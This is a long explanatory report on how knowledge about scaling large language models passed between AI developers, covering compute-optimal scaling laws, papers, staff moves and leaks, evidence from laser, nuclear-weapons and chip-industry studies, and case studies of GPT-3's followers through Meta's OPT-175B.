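# How scaling knowledge passes between AI developers: papers, staff moves, leaks, talks and investor documents

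## What scaling knowledge consists of and how it can travel

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training each new one with more computing power and usually more text. A company that has bought the chips must still know how large a model to build with them, how much text to train it on, and how to keep the training going for weeks without spoiling the result. Scaling knowledge is whatever a developer must know to turn more computation into a better model.

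In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. Within two years other companies had trained several as large or larger. A developer that matches another's larger model, here called a "follower", may have learned how by reading a paper, hiring someone who had done the work before, or picking up a leaked detail. It may also have worked the method out unaided. How it learned matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a scaling result, because withholding the result slows other developers only if they cannot learn the same thing another way.

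### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

The parameters of a model are the numbers inside it that training adjusts; GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Tokens are the pieces of text, whole words or parts of words, that a model works on. English text has more tokens than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports about 1.4 tokens per word in the web pages it used. During training, the model predicts each next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The loss measures the error and is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual token. Developers count the arithmetic in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications.

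A simple count ties these quantities together. To make its prediction for one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. The whole run therefore costs about

C = 6ND

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out the attention operation, by which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, put that at less than 10% of the total for the models they compared. The formula also assumes that every parameter works on every token, which is not so in a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many parallel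 sub-networks.

With a fixed computing budget, a model with twice the parameters can train on only half the tokens, so the developer has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, observe that the largest runs are typically too expensive to repeat, which makes a good estimate beforehand very valuable. Developers can get that estimate from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to results from many small models, then use it to predict how a far larger one should perform.

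### Two rules for dividing a budget

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss followed a power law, falling by a constant percentage with each doubling of scale. With plenty of data, it was proportional to N^-0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%. Ten times the computation, allocated well, lowered it by about 11%. These gains are modest, but they continued at the same rate over eight orders of magnitude of computation, which is useful to know before paying for a run ten times larger than the last one.

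Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a computation budget C, the best number of parameters grows as about C^0.73 and the number of tokens as about C^0.27. Under this result, a developer with ten times the computation would build a model more than five times larger and train it on not quite twice the text. Most of the extra computation goes to model size even though they also found that the loss falls faster with extra data than with extra parameters. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model gets more out of each token, and so needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

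Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, came to a different rule after training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods they fixed the computation at nine levels and varied the size of the model within each level. The loss traced a valley every time. A model to the left of the bottom was too small to make use of its text, and a model to the right had too little text for its size. The bottoms of the valleys lay along a line on which parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate, each as about C^0.5. In another method they fitted a formula to the final losses:

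L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that no model could remove, since text is never wholly predictable. The other two terms are the added error from having a finite model and finite text. Minimising L with 6ND fixed gives a best N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values of α and β, about 0.34 and 0.28, make this exponent 0.46, close to the one half that equal values would give. The rule comes to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

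Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule against Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. They called it Chinchilla, and the rule is now known by that name. On a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single comparison at large scale, though Chinchilla also beat Gopher on nearly every other test they ran.

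GPT-3 illustrates the difference. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule sets the number of training tokens at 20 times the number of parameters (D = 20N), so the computation is C = 6ND = 120N². Solving for N with GPT-3's computation gives a model of about 51 billion parameters.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation |
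|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Same budget, Chinchilla rule | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP |

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that OpenAI would have needed at least 3.7 trillion training tokens and about twelve times as much computation to justify a model with 175 billion parameters. Several other developers copied the Kaplan rule and also chose models that were too large by this estimate.

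The correction is to train on about twenty tokens per parameter and, as the compute budget grows, to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. This is short enough to pass on in a journal, on a slide or over lunch. The recipient does not need to know why the earlier rule was wrong, which took longer to settle. Hoffmann and colleagues partly attributed the error to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' omission of the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and counted all the parameters, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.49; when they left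 out the embeddings, it grew as C^0.74.

The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer that expects many users therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on far more than twenty tokens per parameter.

### Conviction, recipe and know-how

The twenty-token rule is the kind of scaling knowledge that is easiest to pass on. The other two kinds spread differently.

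*Conviction* is the belief, strong enough to spend money on, that a larger training run will pay off. It was scarce in 2020. Brown and colleagues answered critics who had seen only a small gain from doubling a model's size, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and had concluded that continued expansion was "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous best score on that test by eight percentage points. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine models by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with data up to November 2022, suggests that some of the richest developers lacked only conviction. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but seemed not to have seen how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably size would improve it. This judgement rests on a handful of cases and is hard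 to check from outside. If it is right, a convincing demonstration could have done much to persuade such developers to train similar models, even without any technical detail.

The *recipe* consists of the facts that someone can write down: model size, amount of data, architecture, and training settings. Brown and colleagues published much of it for GPT-3, including the 96 layers, the 300 billion tokens, the learning rate, the number of tokens in each training step, and the share of the training mix from each source (60% from filtered web pages, 3% from Wikipedia).

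*Know-how* is skill in carrying out large training runs, which people learn by doing it or from others who have. The GPT-3 paper describes a mistake that more know-how might have prevented. The team tried to filter out training text that also appeared in the tests they planned to use. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they discovered this, retraining was too expensive, so they had to drop several tests. A list of settings would not have prevented this, but an engineer who had already lost results to such a bug would probably have tried the filter on a book first.

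Rethink Priorities roughly estimated that a core team building a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Money could replace some of that experience. With about $10 million for computation, a developer could afford failed attempts and would need only about four people with that experience between them. With about $2 million, it would need the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. For GPT-3 itself, the central estimates were $12 million for the final run and $49 million in total, with about three quarters of the money going to trials and preliminary experiments. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest how much a newcomer saves by hiring someone who remembers which experiments failed.

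Know-how can become a recipe over time. When engineers release software for large-scale training, others can download software that does what only a few people knew how to do before. In its case studies, Rethink Priorities counted such releases among the things that sped up followers. Knowledge is not enough without computing power, which was the main obstacle in the same case studies, ahead of expertise.

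### The channels

A channel is a route by which scaling knowledge gets from one developer to another. There are six to consider:

- A paper reaches everyone at once. It suits the recipe, and strong results can bring conviction too.
- A staff move takes place when a researcher or engineer leaves one developer to found or join another. Such a mover can carry all three parts, and is the most obvious carrier of know-how.
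- A leak is the disclosure of technical facts that the developer had chosen not to publish. It tends to be short, secondhand and difficult to verify.
- Talks, including interviews and conference appearances, let insiders convey what they believe in, sometimes with more candour than their employers' papers.
- An investor document has to persuade people to pay for the next run, so it may contain the planned scale and the reasons for expecting a return.
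- The model's own outputs are open to anyone with access to it. A rival can see from them what scale has bought, and can train its own model on the answers.

Rethink Priorities divided the field differently, into open publication, replication, incremental research and independent discovery of the same result. It left out espionage and leaks by staff because they did not seem to have mattered up to then, so its findings are strongest on papers and what developers built from them. Independent discovery limits the value of every channel, though it is not a channel itself because nothing passes between developers. A paper or leak can save a developer at most the time the developer would have needed to make the discovery itself.

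### When a channel is decisive

To show that knowledge passed through a channel is not yet to show that the channel made a difference. A channel is decisive for a recipient if, without it, the recipient would have been delayed substantially, given all the other channels open to it. The measure is a number of months:

delay due to a channel = (date of the model with that channel closed and the others open) − (date of the model with all channels open)

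"Substantially" has no natural threshold. Half a year would count and a week or two would not. For anything in between, the number of months is more informative than the label.

An invented case shows how the test works. Developer A knows the twenty-token rule. Developer B does not, and plans to start a large run in June. A publishes the rule in March, and in April B hires an engineer from A who knows it. If A had not published, B would have learned the rule from the engineer and still started in June. If the engineer had stayed at A, B would have learned it from the paper. Each channel is sufficient by itself, and neither is decisive because B would have started on time without it. Without either, B would have had to find the rule through its own experiments and would have started in November, five months late.

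Suppose now that the engineer also knows how to stop a large run from failing, and that B would lose four months to failed attempts without her. Her move to B is now decisive because of that know-how. A third developer, C, cannot recruit anyone from A and has only the paper to learn from, so the paper is decisive for C. If A's managers withhold it, they delay C by five months but do not delay B.

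How much a channel mattered depends on the recipient and on the part of scaling knowledge in question. Even if no single channel was decisive, closing several could still have had an effect. Any answer also depends on counterfactuals that nobody can observe. Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, about six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. The 90% confidence interval was one to eighteen months. The study did not account for leaks, so the true delay could have been shorter if an insider had talked.

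The evidence on these delays comes from studies of other industries, the record of developers that followed GPT-3, and the results of staff who moved between developers and of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with few staff from American laboratories. It also comes from the 2023 leaks about GPT-4, talks, investor documents, and the testimony of insiders and security experts.

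## What studies of other industries found about papers and people

Hardly anyone has measured how technical knowledge moves between AI developers. Sociologists and economists have studied it in other fields, including physics laboratories, nuclear weapons programmes and chip makers, and most of their findings concern papers and staff moves. Some interviewed people with the know-how about where they got it. Others counted patents and job changes across a whole industry, which gives larger samples but less detail about what passed between firms.

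### A laser that nobody built from a paper

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work much above half that pressure. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he asked each laboratory that was building one to name any others it knew of, and found seven in total. To check for laboratories he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications and searched for papers citing the original articles, but found no more. He then interviewed people at all seven, and later at the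 North American laboratories that had helped them. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was by then a considerable literature to work from. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, somebody spent a long period at the other laboratory, for instance on a fellowship or student placement. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

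Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Laboratories let visitors in, but many scientists answered only the questions visitors thought to ask. One said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

The other omissions are harder to blame on anyone, because the laboratories with working lasers did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a heavy capacitor and the wire joining it to the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Trying to be too precise could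 do as much harm. One laboratory gave another the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and the second laboratory could not do it. Meanwhile, a different British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked. Collins estimated that not sharing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

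Written sources did help convince British scientists that the principle worked. The inventors had gone ahead despite assurances that it could not, and most British scientists first heard of their success from a short note in *New Scientist*. They got the know-how later, through visits, telephone calls and people.

Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument, because the field was new, the work was hands-on, and few scientists had learned the skills as students. He also accepted that a laboratory could always build the laser without help by reinventing it. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, so a visit could have saved them six months at most.

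### A bomb built from stolen plans

Builders of nuclear weapons have had far more money than Collins's physicists, and at least once had much better instructions. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked how much of the ability to design a bomb exists only in people. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only, and studied the histories of the national programmes. MacKenzie included a version of the study in his book *Knowing Machines*.

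The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected the hard part to be producing the uranium and plutonium. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The idea of the bomb was essentially in place by early 1943, and the staff were occupied with turning it into a physical device. They had to learn, for example, to cast high explosive in exact shapes without cracks or bubbles.

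Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a recruit with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and given up. MacKenzie and Spinardi advised some caution about this testimony, because some of it came from a campaign against a nuclear test ban and designers had an interest in calling their skills irreplaceable. They therefore examined how the weapons had spread.

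The Soviet atomic bomb project is a close historical example of a leak without a staff move. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it, but no member of the American project joined the Soviet one. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb team, decided that copying the American design was safest. His team still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Khariton said that the information from Fuchs did little to reduce the experimental work, and that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He had asked for 70 staff, which his superiors thought was a lot, but he needed many times that number.

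Missing know-how does not explain all of the four years the Soviet programme took to reach its first test. The Soviet Union also had to build an atomic industry from scratch, even with the stolen plans. The plans did save some effort by letting the team pursue fewer approaches in parallel. The British programme fits poorly with the view that people matter most. It had close personal contact with the Los Alamos team, but took five years from its start in 1947 to reach its first test, one more than the Soviet programme, which had Stalin's full backing.

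First tests also give mixed evidence on whether newcomers need experienced designers. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with free access to Los Alamos documents but with few experienced designers and poor relations with the older laboratory. Its first two bombs fizzled in the spring of 1953, one of them too weak to bring down the tower holding it, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried design. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, though most of those programmes had no contact with experienced designers, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that this counts against their argument. They concluded that newcomers without the know-how can succeed but have to reinvent much of what they hoped to copy.

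### Engineers and their patents

Interviews about one laser or one weapon don't show how typical either case is. To study more cases, researchers turned to patents. Each patent lists earlier patents that are relevant to the invention. The applicant must by law disclose the ones they know of, and a patent examiner decides the final list. Researchers treat a citation from one firm's patent to another's as a sign that knowledge passed between the firms.

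Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations to important semiconductor patents. In most regions, distance had little effect on where later inventions that built on a patent came from. In a few, particularly Silicon Valley, they tended to come from nearby, and engineers in those regions often changed employers but seldom moved away. Anyone can read a patent anywhere, so if reading were enough, distance should hardly matter. The pattern fits the idea that knowledge travels with people, but it is a comparison between regions, and Silicon Valley differs from other places in more than its job market.

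Following individual engineers gives a more direct test. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, studied Korea and Taiwan, two countries that had caught up fast. In 1983 the United States granted no semiconductor patents to Korea or Taiwan and 110 to Germany. In 1997 it granted 386 to Korea, 267 to Taiwan and 155 to Germany. To find engineers who had moved, Song and colleagues matched the names on Korean and Taiwanese chip patents from 1975 to 1995 with the names on American ones. They found 78 probable matches and kept 28 after removing the false and doubtful ones. These 28 engineers filed 72 patents before moving and 82 after.

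Song and colleagues matched the patents that the engineers cited after moving with uncited patents from the same technology and period, then compared how often patents in each group belonged to the engineer's old employer. This rules out the possibility that the engineers cited the old firm merely because it held most of the patents in the field. The researchers found that the engineers kept building on the work of the firms they had left. Interviews in Korea and Taiwan also suggested that these engineers had done much to help both countries catch up.

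The sample is small, with only twenty-eight engineers, and it includes only people who patented in both places. An engineer who cites his old firm's patents is using what he knows, but the citations don't show whether his new colleagues learned it from him. That matters especially for know-how, because a follower needs a whole team that can do the work.

In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), the same three researchers asked when a move brings knowledge with it, using engineers who left American firms for firms abroad. The transfer was more likely under three conditions:

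- the hiring firm did not rely heavily on its own earlier work
- the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew
- the engineer worked outside the firm's main line of business

Staff moves within a country and moves abroad passed on knowledge about equally well. A firm gains most by hiring people who can do what it cannot, and gains least if it sticks to its established methods. That would favour newcomers and may explain why established companies do not always gain much from hiring a rival's best people.

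Knowledge also flows back to the firm that loses the engineer, according to *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (2009), a study of semiconductor companies. 

Chip firms were more likely to cite a company's patents after losing staff to it, presumably because former colleagues stay in touch. The effect was strong between distant firms and weaker between neighbours, which had other ways of hearing about each other's work.

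All these studies face the objection that firms do not hire at random. A company that has decided to enter a field will hire people from it and cite its patents, and might have cited them even without the hires. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) avoids this problem by using a change in the law that was unrelated to any firm's plans. In the 1980s Michigan, apparently by accident, began to enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Inventors there then changed employers less often, compared with inventors in states that still did not enforce them. Governments can therefore reduce staff moves, though California, where many AI developers have their offices, does not enforce such agreements. The study did not measure how much knowledge stayed put as a result.

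Some knowledge leaks regardless of the law on hiring. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, asked American firms how soon their rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process. The rivals often knew well before the work was finished. News of such a decision can be enough to convince a rival that the idea is worth pursuing.

### How papers lead to hiring

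Papers can lead to staff moves because they advertise the people who wrote them. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) measured this effect using data on 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020. Good researchers publish more and also get more job offers, so to isolate the effect of publication, the study compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Publication raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

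Researchers who joined top firms published less afterwards, so the hiring firm gained their knowledge while everyone else lost access to some of it. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this meant about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year, plus 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

Findings about hiring between universities and companies may not apply to rivals hiring from each other, but there is some evidence that rivals look for the same signals. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that doing higher-quality work was one of the things that made an inventor more likely to move to another firm. Rivals could judge that work from IBM's patents. AI papers can give more specific signals. The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, ends with a list of who did what, including who built the training infrastructure.

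This link means that withholding a paper can also prevent a hire. In the invented case of developers A and B, A could not delay B by withholding its paper, because B had hired A's engineer. But suppose B knows of her only because her name is on the paper. Without the paper, B would lose five months because it lacked the rule and another four to failed runs because it lacked the engineer. Withholding the paper would then delay B by up to nine months. The definition of a decisive channel assumes that all the other channels stay open, so it misses this effect unless one also asks which of them would have closed too.

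How often that happens depends on what else recruiters know. Scientists in Collins's study found one another through old colleagues and shared supervisors, and one contact began because a physicist had been best man at a wedding. In a small field, people know who is good without reading the author lists. A newcomer from outside the field or from another country depends more on those lists.

### What carries over to AI

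The laser studies apply best to AI where small unrecorded choices decide whether a model trains successfully, as they decide whether a laser works. But much of the know-how in AI ends up in software that others can download, and physicists could not get a working laser that way. Staff moves should therefore be less necessary in AI than in laser building, at least for released methods. The comparison with lasers is closer for the newest methods and for runs larger than any the public software has handled.

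The patent studies apply less well to AI. Chip firms patented much of what their engineers invented, so researchers could trace an engineer's ideas from one employer to the next. AI developers publish many of their methods and keep others secret, and their engineers also know things that can't be patented, such as which learning rates ruined a run. Counting citations would miss most of what such an engineer brings to a new employer. To see whether a hire made a difference, researchers have to compare the dates and quality of the models released before and after.

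The other difference is the time scale. The Soviet copy of a known bomb took four years, and the chip patents span two decades, whereas Rethink Priorities thought OpenAI could have kept a lead of about six months by not publishing. An engineer who needs three months to leave one developer and start useful work at the next has used up half of that lead, while a paper is available to every rival on the day it appears.

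## How GPT-3's followers were built, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published a long paper about GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the trained model and the training software to itself, so anyone who wanted such a model had to build one. Around the start of 2023, Rethink Priorities published Ben Cottier's case studies of how other developers did this.

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. He worked from public documents and consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict text with at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's computation, and used all its parameters to process every token. This last condition rules out mixtures of experts. Seven of his nine cases, including GPT-3, met the definition. The other two were weaker models that interested him because their developers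 had fallen short.

Cottier acknowledged that this was his first major project on AI governance, that his cases were few and all of one kind, and that many of his conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also warned that the sources in his database were not always the most reliable. His dates are firmer than his estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

### Who followed, and when

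DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020 but did not make it public until December 2021. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner. The Korean company Naver was the first to announce a follower, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021. By the spring of 2022 there were nine GPT-3-like models besides GPT-3 itself, including Jurassic-1 from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, Megatron-Turing NLG from NVIDIA and Microsoft, PaLM from Google, and two from China.

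In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B. It was the first model of roughly GPT-3's quality whose weights (the trained parameters) outsiders could obtain, though only if Meta approved their request. It was also the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 outright. The nine earlier developers had each changed something, such as the size of the model or the language of the text. Cottier thought most of them could have made a copy but saw little point, since a new or better model attracts more attention. The long wait for a replica is therefore little evidence of how hard it was to make one.

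The list omits Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. This matters for staff moves because none of the nine followers was a company started by people who had built GPT-3.

### Computation first, engineers second

Cottier ranked computation as the biggest obstacle and engineering expertise as the second, partly because of their costs. In his model of an average project, computation for the final run and all the trials cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). He estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw text cost about $660,000, which is small by comparison. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the period came from a machine learning company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one.

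Two failures illustrate the ranking, the first more clearly than the second. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters, because the chips that the cloud company CoreWeave let it use for free were not enough. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters, had too little training for its size. Cottier could not tell whether its developers had run out of time, money or ideas for fixing a technical fault, and he gave the three explanations about equal weight. The last would count as a shortage of know-how.

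Comparing costs also overstates the importance of computing power relative to talent because, as Cottier acknowledged, it leaves out the difficulty of finding the right engineers at any salary. One researcher told him that universities struggled most with hiring people to write the code for training across many machines. Only teams of ten or more had succeeded, with the possible exception of the one behind BLOOM, a multilingual model that hundreds of volunteers helped to build. Sid Black, one of EleutherAI's main contributors, thought there was a 40 to 50% chance that his group had the necessary talent and lacked only chips. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because a group that hasn't attempted the full training run hasn't faced the problems that come with it.

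The ranking also depends on the follower. It does not hold for DeepMind and Google, which in Cottier's view lacked only conviction. The GPT-3 paper gave everyone else mainly a recipe, which he thought had modest value. He estimated that knowing all the training settings saved a follower about 8% of the total computation (90% interval 1 to 20%). Copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about a month.

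### Megatron-LM and the software gap

A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip. At two bytes each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and the chips Meta used for OPT-175B held 80 gigabytes each. Training software has to divide the model among many chips, have each chip do part of every calculation, and pass the partial results between them fast enough that they don't sit idle. OpenAI never released or explained the software it had used for this.

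In September 2019 the chipmaker NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, the code for its own 8-billion-parameter model. The code splits the calculations inside each layer among several chips. In 2021 researchers extended the method and explained how to configure it for thousands of chips. Cottier found Megatron-LM in the code behind OPT-175B, Jurassic-1, BLOOM and EleutherAI's model. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, remarked that with this code and enough money a high school student could have done it.

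The code also passed on some training settings. A model's weights start as random numbers, and a bad choice of their spread can spoil the training run. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they took this setting for Meta's models from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, citing an example script for a model with 175 billion parameters. Meta's engineers could therefore get a working configuration for a model of GPT-3's size from NVIDIA.

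Cottier did not estimate how many months Megatron-LM saved, but he did estimate that the remaining gaps in public software delayed EleutherAI by two months (90% interval one to six months) and Meta by two weeks (one to six weeks). The difference fits his finding elsewhere that released tools help most where engineers are scarce. It also means that OpenAI's silence about its software did little to delay a large company. NVIDIA profits when more customers can use thousands of chips at once, and OpenAI had no say in what NVIDIA published.

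### How much GPT-3 hurried its rivals

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities above free computing power and public software among the things that sped followers up. OpenAI had deliberately written a dull paper and published it without the usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak. Searches rose steeply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access showed on Twitter that the model could write working software. These demonstrations did more to convince the public than the paper's 75 pages of results, although specialists at rival developers had presumably read the paper.

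His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether the cause was inside knowledge of GPT-3 before its release, the paper, the publicity afterwards, or some mixture. He also used this six-month guess as his estimate of how long the field would have taken to reach GPT-3's result without OpenAI's papers, so neither figure is independent evidence for the other.

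He got to six months by first asking how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than an expert would have expected, and answered 11 months (90% interval 5 to 17). This is a weighted average of three estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | GPT-3 early by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for models far above the average | 2 months | 50% |
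| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |
| Weighted average | 11 months | |

For the average trend, Cottier extended a trend line through the computation used to train earlier models and noted when it reached GPT-3's level. The result depended heavily on which models he included: GPT-3 was nine months ahead of the trend for recent language models, but 75 months ahead of the trend for recent models of every kind. He combined five such lines using weights he chose. He also recognised that the 25-month estimate is probably too long, because the trend reflects average models, while experts in 2020 would have been watching the most expensive ones.

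To correct for that, Cottier observed that models with ten times the computation on the trend line were common, and asked when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation. That happened in July 2020, two months after GPT-3's paper. This estimate carries half the weight, and he judged the tenfold allowance by eye. On his trend for language models, which rises about sixfold a year, a threefold allowance would have given a gap of about ten months, and one somewhat larger than tenfold would have put the date before the paper. He set aside Google's 2016 translation system, which had used some 350 times the computation on the line, as an outlier.

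An unnamed researcher at an AI safety laboratory said offhand that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier used this remark as evidence of when people had expected such a model, although it was about GPT-3's influence, and then used it again as evidence of that influence. He accepted that his interval should be wider because the estimates were not independent.

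He used his judgment to shorten the estimate from 11 months to six. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. Both suggested that rivals were closer behind than the trend implied. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

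### Geoffrey Irving's account

Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and became the last-named author of the Gopher paper. He told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, for use in AI safety research. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

DeepMind's scale-up began about seven months before the GPT-3 paper and, on the most natural reading of "soon after", around or before the scaling-law paper of January 2020, so neither paper can have started it. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, the month Irving left. His move is therefore the most obvious way that confidence in scaling could have reached DeepMind early, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Irving's remarks, as Cottier quotes them, do not cover what he had learned at OpenAI, and nothing in them suggests that he passed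 on confidential results. He could have brought the general view that bigger models are worth building without bringing any numbers. DeepMind might also have begun without him, as several groups were training larger language models every few months.

DeepMind already had a project under way and committed more to it after GPT-3. Irving did not make clear whether "GPT-3" meant the paper, the publicity or earlier word of the model, so his account, one participant's recollection two years later, cannot settle the question Cottier left open. Still, it suggests that publication mattered to DeepMind mainly by making the people who controlled the budget more convinced, and that the engineers needed less persuading.

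### Seventy-eight days at Meta

OPT-175B was 23 months behind the GPT-3 paper, but Meta spent only a small part of that time building it. Cottier put the whole project at 78 days up to the end of training, including 33 days of computation. The final training run ended on 6 January 2022. Counting back gives a start in the second half of October 2021:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper to the start of Meta's project | about 17 months |
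| Start of the project to the end of training | 78 days |
| End of training to release | about 4 months |

Meta built its model quickly, which suggests that it had previously been held back by a lack of will and computation, not by other developers' secrets. Its engineers had a published recipe, and Zhang and colleagues say they largely followed GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of an unstable run. The work took 78 days and the computation needed 33 of them, so even perfect know-how could have saved at most 45 days.

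Meta published its engineers' training logbook, which records how those 45 days went. Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that the release was "unprecedented (to my knowledge)". Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, also described the project at a workshop in December 2022, and Teague (2022) published unofficial notes of her talk in *Has It Trained Yet?*. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 chips for three months. In the first month they made about ten false starts. They began with settings from another Meta project, moved towards those in the GPT-3 paper, and found a fault in the code that divided the model among the chips. The eleventh run was the first serious attempt at the full model, and it too needed repeated stops and changes.

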